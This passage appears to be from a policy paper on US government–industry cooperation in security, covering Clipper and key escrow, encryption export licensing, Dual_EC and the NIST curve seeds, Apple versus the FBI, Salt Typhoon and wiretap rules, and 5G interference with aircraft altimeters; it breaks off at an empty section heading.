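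The Commerce Secretary approved the Clipper chip standard in February 1994. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the chip's escrow feature and still use its encryption, which undermined the government's main reason for promoting the chip.

By July the White House was looking for an alternative to Clipper. Washington Technology's *White House Wants a Clipper Alternative* (1994) reported that NIST was investigating whether a system could work without a classified NSA design. NIST was not reconsidering the more controversial question of whether the government should promote encryption it could bypass.

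### Export licences in return for promises

The administration could not force American companies to build escrow into their products, but it could stop them from selling strong encryption abroad. The State Department controlled encryption exports under the same rules as weapons, and generally allowed mass-market products with keys of no more than 40 bits. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. Producing a strong version for Americans and a weak one for foreigners was expensive, so many companies sold only the weak version. The export rules therefore also limited encryption inside the United States, though no law directly restricted it there.

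In 1996 the administration tried to use export permission as a reward. It replaced "key escrow" with "key recovery", which let approved private companies hold the keys instead of federal agencies. In October Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery products. The rule in the Federal Register (1996) required "satisfactory commitments to build and/or market recoverable encryption items". Companies also had to show progress every six months to keep their permission.

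President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department's export list in November 1996. Commerce was friendlier to exporters, but it still shared control with other agencies. William Reinsch, who ran its export controls, described the arrangement in a February 1998 speech reproduced in *BXA, UK Ban, McCain-Kerrey*, a post by Young (1998) to an internet mailing list. Commerce, the NSA and the FBI met to discuss licensing, and the NSA and the Justice Department helped process applications. Commerce was only starting to list products it could approve without consulting other agencies, and the list so far covered about a fifth of the products it saw. A company that described its product to Commerce had to assume that the NSA would also learn about it.

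The transfer also affected legal challenges by companies and researchers. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein had persuaded a federal judge in California that computer source code was speech and that the State Department's licensing rules violated the First Amendment. After the transfer, he had to challenge Commerce's rules too. The judge also ruled against those, but the government appealed. Another judge, in Washington, dismissed a similar challenge, so companies could not rely on the courts to free them from the controls.

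Many companies accepted Gore's offer. Eleven, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, formed a key-recovery alliance in October 1996, which grew to more than fifty members. By Reinsch's count in February 1998, Commerce had approved 47 companies' plans and was considering five more. More than sixty companies eventually submitted plans.

They were much less certain to build the products. In 1997, when Commerce had approved 32 plans, only eight companies had submitted key-recovery products for review under the new scheme, and Commerce had approved three. Jim Bidzos, head of the encryption company RSA Data Security, belonged to the alliance but wrote in September 1997 that key recovery was "like giving the government the keys" to people's lives. He later told Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, that some members wanted to help, while others only wanted to avoid refusing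 the government outright.

Bidzos's company addressed two audiences, as in Farrell and Gibbons's model. It told the government that it was willing to cooperate and told customers that it opposed government access. The six-month reviews gave officials some way to check companies' progress, but a company could satisfy the reviews for two years without selling many recoverable products.

Meanwhile, the policy was losing support. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government, completed a study that Congress had ordered. The council recommended that no law bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption, that policy follow the market more closely, and that the government loosen export controls gradually without eliminating them. It accepted that police and intelligence agencies had legitimate needs, but concluded that the benefits of widespread encryption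 outweighed its disadvantages.

The 56-bit concession was also becoming less valuable. In July 1998 the EFF demonstrated a machine that found a DES key in less than three days. Companies had promised to redesign their products in return for the right to export 56-bit encryption, which a private group could now break.

The government released the companies from their promises later that year. A Commerce Department report, *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, describes a policy update, announced by Gore in September 1998 and effective at the end of December, that let companies continue exporting 56-bit products without a plan for key recovery. The report maintains that talks with industry had succeeded, because companies were now promoting "recoverable" technologies of their own, but the government had given up its original condition for allowing the exports.

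| Date | What companies could generally export | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1997 | Mass-market products with keys of up to 40 bits | Government review |
| January 1997 | Products with keys of up to 56 bits | One review, a commitment to key recovery and progress checks every six months |
| End of 1998 | Products with keys of up to 56 bits, and stronger ones for certain industries | Review, but no commitment to key recovery |
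| January 2000 | Products with keys of any length, for most users outside countries listed as supporting terrorism | Technical review |

The final step in loosening encryption export controls followed an announcement in September 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. Congress had been considering bills to loosen the controls, and five House committees had passed conflicting versions of one bill. The administration opposed the legislation but then used its own rules to grant much of what industry wanted. Companies still had to show products to the government before exporting them, so officials could still get technical information after they stopped asking for the keys.

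### Standards that people stopped trusting

Most users can't check an encryption standard themselves, so they depend on the reputation of the body that publishes it. NIST's reputation suffered badly over Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator it published in 2006. Encryption products use random numbers to create keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can reconstruct the keys.

Dual_EC relied on two fixed mathematical values supplied without a full explanation of their origin. In 2007 researchers showed that whoever chose the values could have known a secret relationship between them and used it to predict the generator's output. In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the NSA had written the standard and engineered the weakness. The newspaper did not publish the documents, and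 Jarvis and Martin call the sabotage "alleged". That month NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC, and it removed the generator from its guidance in 2014.

Bidzos had led RSA's campaign against the Clipper chip, which openly gave the government access to encrypted communications. RSA later made Dual_EC the default random number generator in its widely used software library. Dual_EC was a standard issued by NIST, a civilian agency, and was suspected of containing a secret backdoor. Outside experts reviewing the affair for NIST in 2014 recommended that it build enough expertise to reject the NSA's advice when necessary. NIST's dependence on the NSA's expertise could again be a problem now that both agencies have a role in testing AI models.

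People also became more suspicious of older standards. In 2000 NIST had published a set of elliptic curves, equations that computers use to create digital signatures and exchange keys. The NSA had supplied a starting number, or seed, for each curve. A standard procedure put each seed through a hash function, which scrambles a number in a way that is hard to reverse, and used the result to set part of that curve's equation.

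This procedure should have stopped the NSA from designing a weak curve and working backwards to a seed. But the agency could have tried a huge number of seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only it knew about. It never explained how it picked the seeds. In *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, Cook (2026) considered suspicion of the NSA reasonable because of what the agency had done with Dual_EC.

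Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) largely settled where the seeds for the curves came from. Using its Claude model, Anthropic found that an ordinary random-number program had generated them, starting from the time on the computer's clock. Before that, cryptographers had for years passed around a story that an NSA mathematician made the seeds by hashing a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise.

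Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer who had offered a reward for the answer, confirmed the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by writing his own version of the program. It reproduced the published seeds from times in 1997 and 1998. He then estimated how much choice the NSA could have had. Two years contain about 63 million seconds (roughly 2²⁶), each a possible starting time. If the agency could also choose among the first 16 suitable curves from each, it had about one billion (2³⁰) options.

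Bernstein and another cryptographer, Tanja Lange, had described a way to hide a weakness that required about 2⁷⁰ options, roughly a trillion times as many as a billion. With only a billion options, the NSA would have needed a secret weakness that affected about one curve in a billion. Outside researchers are unlikely to have missed such a common weakness for 25 years.

The program generates about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others. Valsorda allowed for this by assuming the agency could choose among 16 curves, so the skipped seeds give no new reason to suspect a hidden weakness.

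The suspicion had not stopped companies from using the curves, and most researchers already trusted them, as Anthropic acknowledged. The harm it did is therefore easy to exaggerate, but a few lines of documentation from the NSA could have prevented the suspicion. Dual_EC is stronger evidence of harm, because the NSA's intelligence mission probably did damage a standard that NIST produced for its civilian mission.

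### Apple and the FBI

On 2 December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI seized an iPhone that one of them, Syed Rizwan Farook, had used for his county job. Investigators could not safely try every passcode because the phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses. It also required longer waits between attempts as wrong guesses added up.

Apple's engineers advised FBI investigators, and the company handed over data it already held. On 16 February 2016 the Justice Department obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would disable the iPhone's security protections, so that the FBI could guess the passcode. Apple refused and asked the court to cancel the order.

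The government had a strong case for an exception because it had a search warrant, the phone's owner had agreed to the search, and the user was dead. It also said Apple could keep the special software on its own premises. Apple replied that the government would soon ask for the same help with other phones, and that software made for one investigation would endanger every customer if it leaked. It also argued that Congress had not given courts the power to force a company to write software.

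Some national defence officials did not share the FBI's priorities. In January 2016 the NSA's director, Michael Rogers, called encryption "foundational to the future" and said that arguing about whether to do away with it was a waste of time. In March Defense Secretary Ash Carter told a security conference that he did not believe in back doors. Neither endorsed Apple's refusal, and both thought companies and the government should work together. But their agencies had a reason to want commercial technology to be secure, because they relied on it and foreign spies were trying to break into it. Years later, officials publicly advised Americans to use encrypted messaging.

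The case ended before the judge could rule on it. The day before a hearing in March, the Justice Department told the court that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later the FBI had the data, and the government asked the court to cancel its order. The phone contained only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018).

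Apple had given the FBI information and advice, but the FBI did not tell Apple about the flaw. Knowing about it would have helped Apple protect its other customers. The White House had a process for deciding whether agencies should disclose such flaws to manufacturers, but in April 2016 the FBI said it had bought the use of the method without the technical details a review would need. There is no public sign that the FBI told Apple later.

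*A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, revealed the FBI's internal problems two years later. Within the same FBI division, a cryptographic unit handled phones in criminal cases, and a remote operations unit developed tools for breaking into computers, often for national security work. The head of the remote operations unit said that nobody had asked him for help before a managers' meeting on 11 February, two days after the FBI's director, James Comey, first told Congress that the bureau could not open the phone.

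He then called a contractor that had already completed almost 90 per cent of a solution and asked it to finish. The contractor had a working method by 16 March. He had not offered help earlier because he believed a "line in the sand" barred the use of classified tools in criminal cases. The head of the cryptographic unit denied that such a line existed. He thought one of his engineers had consulted everyone, but he had not asked whom the engineer had contacted.

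Some of this fits Allison's model of organisational routines, but there were also signs of the rivalry described in his governmental politics model. When the contractor succeeded, the head of the cryptographic unit was frustrated that the case against Apple could not continue, and asked his colleague why he had involved the contractor. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, worried that the unit head had kept quiet about a solution in order to win a court ruling. She described the phone as the "poster child" for the bureau's wider campaign over encryption.

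The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that nobody had hidden an existing method of unlocking the phone, and that Comey's statements to Congress were accurate when he made them. But it also found that the head of the cryptographic unit may not have wanted to examine every option. The FBI disputed part of this account, saying that the contractor had developed the method on its own and that there had been no delay. The EFF (2018) concluded that the report supported its long-standing suspicion that the FBI had cared more about a legal precedent than about this phone, but the evidence is less clear than that.

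### Whether agency conflict caused the resistance

The best evidence on this for the 1990s comes from Jarvis and Martin, who asked former participants why the government had abandoned key escrow. They approached 55 people and interviewed 11, including activists, industry figures, and officials from the NSA, the Commerce Department and the White House. Most cited industry's fear of losing foreign customers as a major reason. Bruce McConnell, who had helped lead the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Reinsch thought there were several causes but said everyone understood the policy would fail if companies did not want to make it work.

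These are a few people's memories of events more than twenty years earlier, and lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their own influence. One former NSA official, Richard George, disagreed with the others and gave more weight to the court rulings and public concern about privacy. But his explanation also depends on people rejecting the policy rather than on agencies fighting over it.

The companies' commercial argument may have been weaker than it sounded. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that nobody examined it closely, and suggested that each country could have held the keys for products sold there. But foreign governments gave the companies good reason to worry. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission openly rejected it. Foreign customers who did not want the US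 government to have their keys, such as a German bank, would have cared little whether NIST or the Treasury held them.

The timing also counts against agency conflict as the main cause of the resistance. Companies and individuals objected almost unanimously in 1993, when the NSA, the FBI, the Justice Department and NIST were working together on Clipper. Bidzos recalled Clinton telling him in 1997 that the heads of the CIA, the NSA and the FBI were all urging caution. If division among agencies had caused the resistance, the resistance should have been weaker while the agencies agreed. The change to private key-holders in 1996 addressed the complaint that federal agencies could not be trusted with the keys, but it did not resolve the dispute.

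The president and Congress were in conflict. Pednekar-Magal and Shields argued in a 2003 study that the White House withdrew Clipper because Congress would otherwise have overruled it. Jarvis and Martin dispute that study, and their interviewees gave Congress little weight. Congress's rival bills repeatedly failed, which probably did more to prolong companies' uncertainty than to change their minds about key escrow.

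Differences within the administration probably had more effect on how the policy ended. Commerce officials heard constantly from exporters, and Reinsch came to prefer that foreigners buy American encryption, which the government understood, rather than Israeli, Russian or French products, which it did not. He complained that the FBI's director "never understood" this. Industry's objections may have succeeded partly because Commerce had a reason to listen to them.

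The Apple case fits the same explanation, since Apple objected to writing the software, and a united government would have asked for the same software. But poor coordination inside the FBI may have caused the lawsuit. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General thought that FBI leaders and prosecutors should have known how close the contractor was to a solution before they decided whether and when to take Apple to court. If the two FBI units had spoken in December, the government might never have needed to ask Apple for the software.

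## Wiretap rules and the Salt Typhoon breach of phone networks

Apple could argue in 2016 that Congress had never ordered it to build in access for the police, but American phone companies have been under such an order since 1994. Thirty years later, hackers working for China broke into the phone companies' networks and copied some of the wiretap data. The government then closed or suspended several of the channels the companies had been using to report attacks to it. How the companies behaved before and after that change is useful evidence of what voluntary sharing depends on.

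### What the 1994 act required

Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) because it feared that new phone technology would make wiretaps impossible. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone and internet networks, writes rules under the law. According to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), a carrier must be able to intercept a chosen subscriber's communications, find the available records of who is calling whom, deliver both to the government, and do all this unobtrusively while protecting everyone else's privacy. It does not have to decrypt messages that customers have encrypted themselves.

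The act does not let police dictate the design of a network. A carrier complies if it follows a standard written by its own industry, but anyone who thinks the standard is inadequate can ask the FCC for a better one. In 1998 the FBI asked for nine more capabilities, such as capturing the digits a caller presses after a call connects, and the FCC agreed to six. Phone companies and privacy groups sued, and in 2000 a federal appeals court struck down four of the six, partly because the FCC had not properly considered cost and privacy. The FCC restored all four in 2002 with a fuller explanation. In 2005 it extended the act to broadband and internet phone services at the FBI's request. The two agencies disagreed over details, but the FBI's main opponents were the companies.

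Congress authorised $500 million to adapt equipment that carriers had installed before 1995. Carriers generally paid for newer equipment themselves, though they could ask the FCC to let them recover the cost through their charges. The federal money was for the ability to wiretap and did not cover section 105 of the act, which requires carriers to ensure that an interception on their switching premises can be started only with legal authority and the deliberate help of an employee.

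### What the hackers took

Federal agencies began investigating the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon in late spring 2024, and the public learned of it that September. The group had broken into at least nine American carriers, according to The Record's *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board*. The FCC attributes the group's success to publicly known software flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses". US and allied agencies later warned that the group targeted the large routers at the core of carriers' networks and altered them to keep its access.

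One carrier's weakness could also endanger another. T-Mobile's security team traced suspicious traffic to a router that belonged to a different carrier, then went to the data centre and cut the network cable, according to eSecurity Planet's *T-Mobile Cuts Network Cable to Stop Salt Typhoon Hackers*. A prompt warning from the other carrier might have saved T-Mobile months of searching.

The hackers stole vast amounts of data on who had contacted whom, when and from where, as The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems* reported in December 2024. They also obtained the private communications of a limited number of people, and their targets included presidential candidates. In April 2025 the FBI confirmed that the hackers had copied some information from carriers' systems for court-ordered wiretaps. That information may have been the most valuable to a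 spy agency, because a list of wiretap targets can reveal which of its agents the FBI has found.

The breach partly vindicates critics of built-in access, who had long warned that someone other than the police would eventually use it. But carriers keep call records for their own purposes, so the hackers could have stolen most of what they took even if CALEA had never existed.

### Advice to encrypt

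On 3 December 2024, senior officials from the FBI and CISA, Homeland Security's cyber-defence agency, told reporters that the hackers were probably still inside the networks. The National Law Review reported that CISA found it "impossible" to predict when carriers would remove them, partly because the group had entered each company differently. Security Management's *U.S. Officials Offer Warnings and Guidance* reported that officials therefore recommended that Americans use encrypted communications.

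The FBI had argued for years, including in its case against Apple, that such encryption kept evidence from the police, and it did not entirely give up that position. Its official recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, the bureau's term for encryption that a company can still unlock for a court. Two weeks later CISA, which agreed with the FBI about the danger, advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encryption. The company cannot unlock that kind, so CISA's advice ruled out the access that the FBI wanted to keep.

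### Four channels and what happened to them

| Channel | What it provided | What changed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Investigations of serious breaches by officials and outside experts | Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025 | A bill would create a new board |
| Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) | Private talks between agencies and companies | Homeland Security ended it in March 2025 | A replacement began in July 2026 |
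| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Legal protection for companies that share threat data | It lapsed in September 2025 and again in January 2026 | In force until 11 December |
| FCC security ruling | A duty on carriers to secure their networks | The FCC adopted it in January 2025 and rescinded it in November | Carriers have made voluntary pledges |

The Cyber Safety Review Board had no power to demand documents, so companies cooperated with it by choice. It took up the Salt Typhoon breach in 2024, after the government formed a joint group to respond to it, according to Government Executive (2024). In January 2025 the acting Homeland Security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed the members of the board and of several other committees. His memo, quoted in SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*, cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources".

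A dismissed board member told Axios that the inquiry was still at an early stage (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). A former member expected any successors to start almost from scratch. The dismissals therefore removed the body most likely to publish a report, though there was no finished report to suppress. Four Democratic senators asked for the board's return in May 2025. In November 2026, members of both parties proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026).

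CIPAC was a legal framework that let companies discuss their weaknesses in private with the FBI, CISA and intelligence agencies. Groups that advise federal agencies must usually meet in public, but CIPAC was exempt. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended it effective 7 March 2025. A week later CISA told members that it planned to "get the same authorities through some other name", according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

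That took almost sixteen months. Meanwhile, many dealings between agencies and critical infrastructure operators effectively froze, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Many operators also lost access to government threat intelligence and support, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. The replacement, ANCHOR-CI, is also exempt from the open-meetings law. A source told CyberScoop that Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, wanted to repair relations with operators who felt abandoned.

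The 2015 act shares its initials with the agency CISA but is separate from it. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a hacker's server, and measures for defending against attacks. A company that shares these gets limits on its liability, exemption from freedom-of-information requests, and an assurance that it has not given up legal privilege, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. A legal update on Mondaq also lists protection from antitrust claims and limits on how regulators may use the information. The limits on regulators are close to the safe harbour missing from the 2026 AI order. But the act is a poor fit for a company's admission that it left a router unpatched for years, because that is neither a threat indicator nor a defensive measure.

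Congress gave the act a ten-year life and failed to renew it before the government shut down on 1 October 2025. Six weeks later, Congress extended it to 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The act lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed a renewal that applied retroactively from the first expiry, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A stopgap law then moved the deadline to 11 December, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

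The White House wants a ten-year renewal of the cyber information-sharing law. Major business groups also want one and are trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026).

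Lawyers had expected companies to share less during the gaps, but Computer Weekly judged that the first gap had a limited practical effect. Companies may have assumed that Congress would renew the act, or they may have had contracts and habits that did not depend on it. Neither explanation would necessarily hold if the act expired permanently.

### The FCC's ruling and its reversal

On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC reinterpreted section 105 of CALEA to require carriers to prevent all unauthorised interception. It said they were unlikely to manage this without basic precautions across the whole company, such as changing default passwords and fixing known flaws, because even a well-protected switch is vulnerable if hackers can reach it through an ordinary office system. The FCC also proposed rules that would require carriers, broadcasters and other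 companies to write cybersecurity plans.

Three trade groups asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and on 20 November a new majority did so by two votes to one. Part of the new majority's legal case was strong. Section 105 refers to interceptions "within its switching premises", and several courts have read the relevant definition of interception to cover live communications but not stored data. The earlier majority had also acted without asking for public comment. Those objections could have led to a narrower rule. Commissioner Anna Gomez, who dissented, had proposed a bipartisan process to write one, but the new majority declined.

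The new chairman, Brendan Carr, also thought the ruling discouraged cooperation. He recalled hearing in January 2025 that it would "deter the productive collaboration that is necessary today". The trade groups agreed, calling the ruling "prescriptive and counterproductive" in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025).

But the FCC's own account of 2025 does not support this well. During the ten months the ruling was in force, according to the trade groups, carriers fixed flaws faster, searched harder for intruders and joined regular briefings with federal agencies. They set out further commitments in a letter on 16 October, five weeks before the vote. They may have cooperated partly to get rid of the ruling, which would mean the threat of a rule helped. Or they may have paid it little attention, since Carr had opposed it from the start and was unlikely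 to enforce it.

The commitments are hard to check. Carriers took the security measures "where practical and commensurate with the risk", and the FCC set no deadlines or tests. Gomez called such promises "handshake agreements without teeth". In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill under which government and industry would write voluntary standards within 18 months of its passage (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). A carrier could choose to have independent assessors certify the company, which would at least give outsiders something to compare with its promises.

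### What the carriers told investigators and Congress

According to the trade groups' letter, some carriers quickly gave threat indicators to federal law enforcement, and officials used them to help other carriers remove the hackers. The trade groups probably show the companies at their best, but their account is consistent with the detailed technical guidance that the agencies published.

The public heard much less. In January 2025 an AT&T spokesman told The Washington Times (2025), "We detect no activity by nation-state actors in our networks at this time." Verizon thought it had contained the threat. Outsiders could not confirm either company's assessment without seeing the evidence.

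Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked for that evidence in June 2025. AT&T and Verizon confirmed that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, had assessed their networks, but they would not hand over its reports. Cantwell then asked Mandiant, which did not provide them either, "apparently at the direction of AT&T and Verizon", according to *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*, a February 2026 release from the committee's Democratic side.

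The companies have said little publicly about why they refused. Nextgov/FCW's *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports* (2026) reports that AT&T and Mandiant declined to comment, and Verizon did not immediately answer Broadband Breakfast. Cantwell complained that they had withheld the reports "without any compelling reason", so they may have given her a reason she rejected. They could have had legitimate reasons to refuse. A detailed list of weaknesses would help other hackers if it leaked, and a company that gives Congress a confidential report may find it harder to keep the same report out of a lawsuit. Neither concern would have prevented the companies from offering a private briefing or an edited copy.

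Cantwell could only ask, because members of the minority party cannot issue subpoenas on their own. She wanted the committee to question both chief executives at a hearing, but a spokesperson replied that the committee had already discussed Salt Typhoon at a December hearing. A House committee, by contrast, subpoenaed three Chinese state-owned carriers that had refused a voluntary request, and found that they still had equipment in American data centres years after the FCC barred their services, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing contests House Salt Typhoon report as Congress weighs a wider cleanup*.

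### Whether lawyers discouraged disclosure

A more serious allegation appeared in June 2025. A person familiar with the matter told Defense One (2025) that outside lawyers had told security staff at two unnamed major carriers not to look for signs of Salt Typhoon. Route Fifty's longer version, *US agencies assessed Chinese telecom hackers likely hit data center* (2025), adds that several carriers had used legal strategies to avoid disclosing that they had been hacked.

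Both articles tell the same story, so the second does not corroborate the first. The claim about the lawyers rests on one anonymous person, and neither article gives the lawyers' reasons. Techdirt's *Salt Typhoon Hack Keeps Getting Worse* plausibly inferred that the companies feared liability and government oversight. Publicly traded companies must disclose serious cyber incidents to investors, and many states require reasonable security. Washington State sued T-Mobile in January 2025 over an earlier breach. A carrier that finds an intruder may have to tell several bodies that can punish it, which gives it a reason not to look. But the lawyers may also have wanted an outside firm to search, so that the results would be privileged and staff would not disturb the evidence.

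CISA and the FBI kept separate lists of likely victims, and the lists did not match. The mismatch looks more like a result of what Allison calls organisational routines than of a fight between the agencies, but the effect on a carrier could be similar. A company that had told one agency everything might still be missing from the other's list.

### Which loss mattered most

The gaps in the 2015 act probably mattered least. The act was fully in force when AT&T and Verizon first refused to release the Mandiant reports and when the story about the lawyers appeared, so its lapse months later cannot explain either. The act's protection may still be valuable. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that 35 industry groups asked Congress in November 2026 to extend it. But these groups benefit from the protection, and a warning about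 future sharing is weaker evidence than a recorded fall in sharing would be.

The effect of the missing FCC rule is harder to judge. The ruling dealt with securing networks and did not require carriers to share anything, and nobody tried to enforce it. It matters to sharing mainly because a binding standard would have given officials a reason to ask for proof. Without one, Cantwell had to rely on the companies' goodwill.

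The evidence is strongest, though still incomplete, for the loss of trusted bodies. Contact between companies and agencies fell after CIPAC closed, and the government spent more than a year building a substitute, which suggests that officials missed it too. However, the reports describe critical infrastructure operators in general, and phone companies still had other ways to reach the FBI and the NSA. CISA was also losing staff, so it might have had fewer useful conversations even if CIPAC had survived. There is no public count of what carriers reported before and after these changes, so it is impossible to measure how much each contributed.

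Homeland Security's leaders closed the two bodies, Congress let the act lapse, and the FCC reversed itself after an election. Rivalry between agencies explains little of this. Krasner's argument that presidents are responsible for what their agencies do fits the closures well. For companies, the effect was much like that of a divided government, because assurances from one set of officials did not bind the next.

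AI developers could face the same problem with the information that officials need most. A law like the 2015 act might protect a developer that reports the technical traces of an attack on its systems, but it would give much less protection to one that explains how its own safeguards failed. The information that AT&T and Verizon kept from Congress was closer to the second kind.

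## 5G near airports: the FCC, the FAA and the carriers' promises

After Salt Typhoon, phone companies made security pledges that were vague and hard to check. A few years earlier, some of the same companies had made and kept much more precise promises to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety but has no power over their licences. The FAA feared that new 5G signals would give landing aircraft false height readings. The FCC had sold carriers the right to send those signals and thought its rules already dealt with the risk.

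### How 5G can disturb an altimeter

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by sending a weak signal towards the ground and detecting the reflection. Altimeters use frequencies from 4.2 to 4.4 gigahertz (GHz). Satellites had long used the neighbouring C-band, from 3.7 to 4.2 GHz, but their signals were too weak to interfere with altimeters. In 2020 the FCC opened the part of the C-band from 3.7 to 3.98 GHz to 5G, which uses far more powerful transmitters. That left a gap of 220 megahertz between 5G and the altimeters.

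Interference can cross such a gap in two ways. A strong 5G signal can overwhelm an altimeter that filters out neighbouring frequencies poorly, which better filters on aircraft help prevent. A 5G transmitter can also leak a little power into the altimeters' own band, which limits on transmitters help reduce. An engineer told a House hearing, summarised in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Communication Breakdown*, that older altimeters are especially vulnerable because their designers expected neighbouring frequencies to be quiet.

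Altimeters also feed data to automatic landing systems and ground-collision warnings. In January 2022 the FAA warned that interference could keep a Boeing 787's engines and brakes from switching to landing mode, so the aircraft might not stop on a wet or snowy runway.

### The objection that the NTIA did not pass on

Boeing had asked the FCC for a gap of 100 megahertz, and the FCC chose one more than twice as wide. In February 2020 the commission concluded that this gap and the limits it set on power "should offer all due protection" to altimeters, as quoted in 5G Americas' *Mid Band Spectrum and the Co Existence with Radio Altimeters* (2021), an industry paper.

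That October, RTCA, an aviation standards body, published a study based on laboratory tests of altimeters. It predicted harmful interference "on all types of civil aircraft", according to an FAA directive in the Federal Register (2021). Wireless industry witnesses at the House hearing called the study flawed because it assumed the worst case throughout. Representative Rick Larsen replied that aviation is a "business of improbable scenarios".

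On 1 December 2020, a week before the FCC was due to auction the frequencies, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2020) and its agency the FAA wrote to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that represents federal users of the airwaves. They asked the NTIA to seek a delay and to place their letter in the FCC's public record.

The NTIA did neither. Its acting head, Adam Candeub, later told CNN that he had held the letter back because the agency's engineers disagreed with it. According to the Eno Center, the FAA could have sent the letter directly to the FCC but chose not to.

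The FCC knew about the concern anyway. On 7 December the manufacturers' association GAMA (2020) and other aviation groups cited the RTCA study and asked the commission to suspend the auction. A formal objection from the government's own air-safety regulator would probably have been harder to set aside, but the FCC never had to answer one. In Allison's terms, one official stopped the dispute in the regular action-channel.

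The auction went ahead and raised about $81 billion. AT&T and Verizon together spent $68 billion, according to 9to5Mac.

### What the carriers promised

The two companies planned to switch on their new service on 5 December 2021 but agreed to wait a month. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that on 24 November they also pledged to run it at reduced power everywhere for six months, with lower limits near airports.

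The FAA could not order a carrier to turn off a transmitter, but it could restrict aircraft. In December it issued directives that allowed it to ban low-visibility landings wherever 5G might interfere. As of 5 January, pilots would have been unable to land in low visibility at the 88 airports most directly affected. The carriers agreed to wait another two weeks and to create buffer zones around 50 airports, where they would turn off or adjust transmitters. They announced a further buffer on 18 January and launched the service the next day.

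| Promise | When made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the launch | November 2021 and January 2022 | Kept; service began on 19 January 2022 |
| Give the FAA transmitter locations and power levels | January 2022 | Kept; the FAA used the data to redraw the buffer zones |
| Limit signals around airports for six months | January 2022 | Extended to July 2023, with gradual loosening |
| Limit signals at 188 airports and cap leakage into the altimeter band | March 2023 | Due to expire in January 2028; the largest carriers have offered to extend to the end of 2030 |

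AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and UScellular made the 2023 promises in a letter to the FCC. According to the consultancy Cenerva, the letter gave an expiry date and provided for a mid-term review. Shepardson (2023) reported in *Verizon, AT&T to get full C-Band use, extend some 5G safeguards* that the carriers could use the C-band at full power in return.

Smaller companies had also bought licences but at first promised nothing. In October 2022 the FAA admitted that it had "no authority" to make the other 19 licence holders take the same precautions, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026) records that all 19 had made commitments by July 2023.

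The FCC (2026) found that the carriers had kept to the 2023 cap on leakage. The FCC had reason to present its policy as a success, but the FAA, which had opposed that policy, also credits the carriers' precautions with keeping flights safe.

Airlines also had to fit filters or new altimeters. In June 2022 the FAA set a target of July 2023 for most large airliners. The airline association IATA (2022) called such announcements "unrealistic" because the FAA had not yet approved the equipment and suppliers could not guarantee delivery. The FAA still banned airliners without approved altimeters from low-visibility operations after 30 June 2023, according to AAAE's *FAA Finalizes Deadlines for Airlines to Retrofit Airplane Altimeters* (2023). More than 85 per cent of the US airline fleet was ready as that deadline approached, and airlines finished the rest by the end of September, according to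 the FAA's *5G and Aviation Safety*.

### What the transmitter data changed

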